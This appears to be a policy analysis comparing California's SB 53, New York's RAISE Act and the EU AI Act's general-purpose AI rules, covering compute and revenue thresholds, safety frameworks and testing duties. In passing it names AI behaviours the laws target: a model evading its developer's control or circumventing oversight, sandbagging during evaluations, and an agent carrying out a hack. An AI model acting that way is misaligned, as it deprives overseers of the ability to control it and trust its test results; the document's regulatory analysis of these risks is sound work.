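# California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's general-purpose AI rules as a common safety floor

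## The three laws and what a common safety floor would mean

Three laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's AI Act, through its rules for general-purpose AI. Depending on the law, a company must test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for handling severe risks, report serious accidents, or do all three. SB 53 is in force. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since 2 August 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

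One argument for such laws is that they keep careful developers from losing business to less careful ones. Suppose two developers finish comparable models in the same week. One spends six weeks testing whether its model would help an amateur build a biological weapon and fixing any problems it finds. The other releases at once, and for six weeks it has the better product on the market. Some of the customers it wins in that time will never switch. The careful developer therefore pays for staff and computing time and also loses business. If a rule requires both developers to spend the six weeks, the careful one still pays for the work but no longer loses business to its rival by doing it, and the lost business may well be the larger cost.

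The sponsors of the two state laws made this argument. Senator Scott Wiener said in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the California bill would turn leading developers' voluntary commitments into law and so "establish a level playing field". The office of Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, went further in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), promising that no company would have a reason to cut corners. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill, she called the two state laws a "unified benchmark", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Axios reported that industry lobbyists also wanted uniformity, but because they preferred the certainty of one set of rules to several. That aim differs from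 a common safety floor, since two states can have identical rules that demand very little.

### Four conditions for a uniform floor

A uniform floor is a legal minimum that binds every serious competitor equally, so that none gains by doing less. A law has to meet four conditions to provide one.

1. It covers all the relevant competitors. A competitor is relevant if it could take business from a careful developer by releasing sooner, wherever it has its headquarters and however little it earns.
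2. It demands the same kinds of work from each. If one developer must assess its model for weapons-related knowledge while its rival need only publish a contact address and a release date, the rival still gets to market first.
3. It fixes a minimum level. "Test your model" describes an afternoon with a questionnaire as well as three months with outside specialists, and competition pulls developers toward the afternoon.
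4. Breaking it costs more than it gains. If a company has an even chance of escaping a $1 million fine, the fine amounts to an expected cost of $500,000, and a few weeks' lead in a large market can be worth far more than that. Court orders and a damaged reputation count on the cost side too.

A law can meet some of these conditions and not others, and it can meet a condition only partly. A rule that binds nine out of ten competitors removes most of the business a careful developer would lose by being careful, unless the developer's customers would switch to the tenth. A low floor can still do some good. If it sits below what careful developers already do, it requires nothing new of them and makes less careful developers improve, but the careful ones can still lose business over any precautions they take beyond it.

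There is also a reasonable case against complete uniformity. The same duty is a greater burden for a company of fifty people than for Google, so California's legislators split the duties into two tiers and applied the heavier one to companies with large revenues. This reduces the burden on small firms but weakens coverage, because a small firm with a powerful model is the kind of rival that might release early. How much this matters depends on how many such firms exist.

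### Rules about results, process and disclosure

Whether a law sets a minimum level of safety depends largely on the kind of rule it contains. A rule about results sets how safe the model must be. A rule about process sets what work the developer must do, regardless of the findings. A rule about disclosure requires the developer to tell the public or the government what it does, but lets the developer decide what to do.

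The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a result rule, which forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The final law does not include this ban.

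Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is an example of a process rule. It requires providers of the most capable class of models to test and evaluate them, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice spells out this duty (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025).

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including the points at which it would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors and its protection of the model against theft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But the developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, which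 makes the law something like a process rule in which the regulated company chooses the process.

Nobody can yet measure the probability that a model will contribute to a hundred deaths, so a result rule, otherwise the obvious way to build a floor, would be hard to apply. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Without one, a court would have had to define "unreasonable", quite possibly after the harm had occurred. Process rules are easier to enforce, since an inspector can establish whether a test took place, but a developer can satisfy a loosely worded one with a weak test. Disclosure rules set no minimum standard of safety. If they work, it is because customers, insurers or prosecutors compare what companies do and treat the worse ones accordingly. Where the law makes a company's published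 promises binding, as in California, a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could breach.

### Training compute and frontier models

All three laws pick out the models they cover largely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. During training, computers run text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. Every pass takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the count of them all. For models of the usual design a rule of thumb gives the total:

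operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold of 10^26 in the California and New York laws. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips together would need a little under four months. The laws count the total number of operations, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point describes the unit as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

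Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model, and because more of it has generally produced more capable models. But it is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with fewer operations, and the committee's staff concede that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The EU calls it a general-purpose AI model. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, use "frontier model" loosely to mean the most capable foundation models of their day. The California and New York laws use the term for foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model can therefore be a frontier model in the loose sense but fall far below the threshold California later adopted. One of the report's examples from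 March 2025 is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, it would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold, far more than any developer had reported using by then.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have imposed rules of all three kinds on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope.

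Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols.

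These objections do not explain very well why he signed SB 53, a year later to the day. It uses the same compute threshold as the earlier bill, reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and takes no more account of where a model is used. The main difference is that its duties are lighter, without the ban on release, the shutdown requirement, the audits or the board.

The expert report came between the two bills. After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to lead a working group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues, who drafted it, endorsed no bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". They argued that developers know most about their own models, so policy should start by requiring them to publish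 what they know, and then give outsiders the means to check it: protection for employees who report dangers, legal shelter for independent evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release. As a cautionary case, they cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 on these recommendations in July 2025. That summer's version would have required each large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it had kept to its own safety protocol, according to the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed the audit requirement in September in response to opposition, and at the same time cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The working group's leaders responded cautiously, writing that the law "moves us towards"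 the principles of their report, in a statement in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

California's work on verification is unfinished. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a forum post, reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification. It adds that California still has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. After an OpenAI agent carried out a hack that SB 53 did not cover, Wiener called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

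### The RAISE Act and its rewriting

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the ban on unreasonably risky releases still in it. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsors then agreed on a chapter amendment. Under this New York custom, the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one to change it. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. Early summaries, such as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), therefore describe the original version, which will never apply.

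The final RAISE Act is California's text with additions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that it dropped the release ban and a test based on computing costs that would have covered companies with little revenue, including Chinese ones. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and won a new oversight office. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the other sponsor, took the outcome as proof that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling. Nearly all developers operate in both states, so they have to meet the stricter wording.

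### Chapter V of the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Chapter V of the act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

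The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other parties, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. It was due on 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply, as *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Act sets the legal minimum, and the Code is a voluntary way to meet it. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025).

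The entries below describe the three laws as of early December 2026. The New York entry draws on the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Main dates | Public bodies in charge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for reports; Attorney General for penalties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
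| New York RAISE Act | Passage June 2025; signature 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General for most penalties | Effective 1 January 2027; registration of large developers open |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | Code of Practice 10 July 2025; duties apply from 2 August 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

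## Which developers and models the laws cover

New York copied its definitions from California. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on later training therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone.

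A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to and intends to use that much computing, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. Because the definition depends on the computing that the developer itself used, a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model most naturally falls outside it. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law the same way in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which says that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. California's failed SB 1047 would have gone further by treating a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

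### The $500 million line

A frontier developer becomes a large one if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million. Both statutes add in the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. They count all revenue, including revenue from outside AI and outside the state. A laboratory owned by a conglomerate with revenue above the threshold is therefore "large" from its first day. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the laboratory.

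Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing stays below the threshold. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $300 million in 2026 would remain in the lighter tier throughout 2027, even if it was earning $300 million a month by March.

| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
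| Publication | Short transparency report at each release | Safety framework; risk assessment summaries in the transparency report |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use |
| False or misleading statements | Ban covers statements about catastrophic risk | Ban also covers statements about compliance with the framework |
| Employees (California only) | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Anonymous internal reporting channel |
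| Registration (New York only) | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the oversight office's costs |
| Civil penalties sought by the Attorney General | None | Yes |

The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law, but neither act sets a fine for it.

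### The EU's presumption and its power to designate

The EU's rules start at a much lower compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are those whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. The developer's revenue does not affect the classification.

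A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A developer may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk in its notice, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as a rebuttal, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as still posing systemic risk. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the presumption should become easier to rebut for a model at 2 × 10^25 operations as the most advanced models improve.

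The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge note that "most advanced" is a vague standard that gives the Commission broad leeway. This makes the rule less predictable for a developer planning a model, but it lets the EU respond when somebody builds a very capable model with less compute. California and New York have no equivalent power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any current state law.

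Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original used, and the original carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. The guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

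### Territory and exemptions

Having its headquarters elsewhere doesn't by itself exempt a developer from any of the three laws. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". California's has no clause on territory, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that it may therefore reach developers outside the state. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, whether for payment or free of charge. A developer can avoid the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the provider's duties.

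New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. California has no academic exemption. The difference hardly matters for a common floor, since a university doing research is rarely a commercial rival.

Open-source exemptions could matter much more, because a company can win users by giving a model away. Neither state's law includes one. The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, and exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Both exemptions apply only if the provider doesn't charge for the model and the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models with systemic risk face the full set of duties.

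### Companies covered now

Neither state has an official list of covered companies yet. SB 53 doesn't create a register. New York's RAISE Act requires a new oversight office to publish the names of large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but the act is not yet in force. For now, outsiders have to infer coverage from a company's revenue and training compute, and many developers don't disclose their training compute.

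The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counted roughly five frontier laboratories in June 2026. CSIS names five companies that have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives a longer list of candidates. It counted twelve companies with published safety policies, which are those five plus Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

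Having a safety policy does not prove that the laws cover a company, since it can write one without ever training a model above 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are almost certainly large frontier developers. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia earn far more than $500 million a year, so whether they qualify depends only on compute. Cohere and Magic are much smaller and might fall below the revenue or compute threshold. For Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, it is uncertain whether they meet the compute threshold and whether they have enough connection to California and New York.

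No Chinese company appears on METR's list. Alibaba's revenue is far above the revenue threshold, but its models may fall below the compute thresholds. Its small reasoning model QwQ-32B would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of training text to reach even the EU's threshold, which is the lower one.

### Five hard cases

In California and New York, a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with just over 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish the short transparency report, which includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't need a safety framework or risk assessment, and it faces no civil penalty under either act. A rival with an identical model but $600 million in revenue must do all of these things and can face civil penalties. In the EU the two companies have the same duties, because both models used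 more than ten times the threshold amount of computation.

Neither state law covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model or rich its developer. That amount is five times the EU threshold, so in the EU the developer must notify the Commission and either comply or rebut the presumption. If the developer later uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and both state laws cover the model too.

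Distilled models are harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. The state laws count the operations used in the original training run and in later modifications to a preceding model. A student with newly trained weights is most naturally a separate model, so the teacher's operations don't count towards its total. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 10^24, the student's total would be 10^24. A lawyer could argue that the student is a modification of the teacher, and little in the text settles the question. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models, but the final version does not.

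In the EU, the treatment of a distilled model depends on who distills it. The Commission defines a single model broadly, counting a provider's later development of a model, including distillation, as part of the original model's lifecycle. A developer would therefore struggle to avoid its duties by releasing only the student model. If a different company trains the student, the model may well fall below 10^25 FLOP, and the systemic-risk duties would then apply only if the Commission designated it.

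California defines a frontier model by its training, so a model that never leaves the company still counts as one. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, and the developer must submit summaries of its risk assessments to the state. But a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model to a third party, and giving outside evaluators access doesn't count as deployment. A smaller developer could therefore use a frontier model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. New York's rules are similar, except that they don't cover a model both developed and operated entirely outside the state.

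The AI Act applies to models placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines also count some internal use as placing on the market, if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An internal model that handles a bank's loan applications would probably qualify. It is unclear whether a model that only helps researchers design its successor would, although such use could give its developer a valuable lead over competitors.

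The last case is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, from a foreign developer with large revenues. If training took more than 10^26 operations, California's law appears to cover the developer, and New York's probably does too once somebody runs the model there. Uploading the model for download in the EU places it on the EU market. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the state laws don't apply to the model, and an American cloud company can host it and sell access to it without becoming a frontier developer. Neither the developer nor the cloud company then owes either state a safety framework or an incident report for the model.

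### Whether serious competitors fall outside

The first condition of a uniform floor seems close to being met among the few American companies competing to have the best model. All of them probably exceed both thresholds by a wide margin, so none could gain an advantage over the others by avoiding coverage.

A well-funded laboratory with low revenue falls outside that group, so it could train a leading model and release it without the assessments its larger rivals have to make. According to California Legislature records, SB 53's author justified the compute threshold by saying that companies above it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If that were always true, the threshold would affect few small companies. But renting ten thousand of the chips described earlier for a little under four months, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $56 million. Staff, failed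 experiments and inefficient use of the chips would raise the cost, perhaps severalfold, but a start-up with rich investors and no sales could still afford it.

Cheap models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are probably the larger gap. Customers who need the best available system seldom choose them, but many customers need only a good system at a low price, and a careful developer can lose their business to a company with no duties under the state laws. The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models, but it can't equalize conditions in America because a developer can release a model there first and in Europe later, or never.

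### Fixed thresholds and falling costs

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and the Commission considers it useful because one threshold can replace separate ones for model size and training data. But training compute is only a proxy for ability, and it leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers questions. Some models perform much better when they have longer to reason.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so a fixed threshold will over time cover developers who are far from the frontier. Better training methods also let capable models fall below the threshold. If these methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Soon after that, it would fall below the EU's presumption threshold as well.

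So the compute threshold becomes a worse test of danger over time. It should last longer as a test of which developers lead the field, because the leaders tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models and keep their total computing high. California's legislators anticipated part of this, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

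The revenue threshold is meant to spare smaller companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts and is a fair sign of whether the company can afford compliance staff, but it does not indicate how dangerous a model is. The choice of $500 million was also partly political, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase to that figure among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

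New York dropped a spending test, which Hunton put at more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. That test was better suited to a common floor because it would have covered a rich start-up before its first sale.

### California's procedure for updating its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. An earlier draft, which CalMatters reproduces, would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered model directly. The European Commission has a similar power to adjust the AI Act's compute threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

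The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so California's number could become harder to change if the bill passes.

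Pressure for a broader scope has since grown. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Later that month, the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) called for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If that wording is taken literally, the standards would apply regardless of compute or revenue, so both the $400 million start-up and Google would have to meet them.

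## What must be tested, and who sets the standard

California and New York require every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but the developer chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. The EU requires testing directly. Its Code of Practice also limits how a developer may judge the results, but the developer still decides what result is good enough.

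The state frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk. In the amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate modeled on California's text, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook. Because it is limited to these kinds of incident, a framework also need not cover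 a model that misleads millions of voters.

### Ten topics, with the answers left open

California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters on which a large developer must describe its approach. New York's list is the same:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
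3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
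9. internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

The thresholds have the most effect on how safe a model has to be. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer would treat the model as a possible source of catastrophe, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a pathogen. The statute refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer sets them and decides how to measure whether a model has reached them. The developer also chooses its safeguards and its procedure for approving a release. For example, a framework could require three executives to weigh the test results against the commercial benefits, and the company would comply by having them do so.

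It is unclear whether the state laws require a test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a developer could say it doesn't assess them. The statutory definition of a framework probably rules that out, because it calls for documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But a short automated quiz might count as a protocol for assessing risk.

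The item on standards could eventually create a common minimum. If a standards body published a widely accepted test for biological risk, every large developer would have to describe its approach to incorporating that test, though it could still say that it had considered the test and preferred its own.

New York's requirement to describe everything "in detail" partly restores a requirement that California dropped. An earlier draft of SB 53, which CalMatters reproduces, called for a protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators later struck that phrase, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked them for changing the level of detail. "We test for meaningful assistance to novices" may be enough for California, while New York could expect the developer to explain what counts as meaningful and how it measures assistance.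 More detail makes a weak test easier to spot but doesn't make it unlawful. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* lists how much detail to expect among the choices California now faces.

### The duty to follow the framework

Both states let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. A company that promised two weeks of outside testing would now violate the law if it skipped them when a rival released early. Without such a law, it would risk little beyond embarrassment. Anthropic supported SB 53, and argued in its letter to the committee that without the law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

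The force of the duty depends on how the developer words its promises. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept the promise "we will not release a model above this threshold until outside experts have tested our safeguards", but has little to check if the company wrote "we will consider outside testing where appropriate". The duty therefore gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence. New York's demand for detail discourages vague wording, though a developer can still describe a discretionary process at great length.

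### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may also change the framework at any other time. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither state's law defines "material", requires anyone outside the company to approve a change, or forbids a change that weakens the framework.

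Suppose a model exceeds its developer's risk threshold on 1 March. Management raises the threshold on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March. The company has until 1 April to publish the new framework, four weeks after the release. It could justify the change by saying that competitors have already released comparable models, which is reasoning that a common floor should make unnecessary.

The maneuver has some risks. The company must publish a transparency report by 3 March that summarizes its assessments and their results, so an attentive reader might notice that the model fails the version of the framework still on the company's website. A prosecutor could also argue that the published version binds the developer until it publishes another, though the statutes don't settle this. And since a framework must describe the developer's approach to updates, a company could bind itself in advance,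 for instance by promising that its board will vote on any higher threshold. It would have to keep that promise as long as it stayed in the framework.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes it harder to weaken a framework. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It must log how and why the text changed in each update, and send the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming the update. Once the model is on the market, it must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. This assessment must happen at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a near miss casts doubt on the framework. A signatory could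 still raise one of its thresholds, but it would have to argue to a regulator that the looser framework was still state of the art.

### Article 55 of the AI Act

EU law requires testing directly, regardless of what the developer has written. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior or get around the safeguards. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents.

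Systemic risk under the EU rules is broader than catastrophic risk under the state laws. It has no minimum number of deaths, and it covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale.

Article 55 doesn't name a test, a passing score or a deadline for testing. The Act's introductory notes are more definite about timing. They call for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties of their own. Article 55 also refers to "standardized protocols", but Bommasani and colleagues' remarks on the state of AI evaluation suggest that the field is less settled than the phrase implies. Providers may rely on the Code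 until the EU has a harmonized technical standard.

### From risk to release under the Code

The Code turns Article 55 into a series of steps that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to infrastructure or democratic processes, and can't avoid assessing a risk by leaving it out of its framework.

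The testing rules guard against a common mistake, which is to test a model lazily and conclude that it can't do much. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. If a criminal group could fine-tune the model or give it software tools, typing in simple questions isn't enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model performs below its real ability during the evaluation, known as sandbagging. They need expertise in the risk they are testing for, and the Code lists a doctorate or three years of relevant work as indications of it. If a release decision relies on safeguards, the company must also test how well they withstand attacks.

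The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for imperfect tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment after adding safeguards.

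This goes well beyond the state laws, because a bad result has a consequence that the developer can't omit from its framework. But the developer still defines the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the finding. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" leave it a good deal of discretion, and the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to challenge how a company uses that discretion. The experts who led the drafting recognized this problem, and their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* endorsed expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

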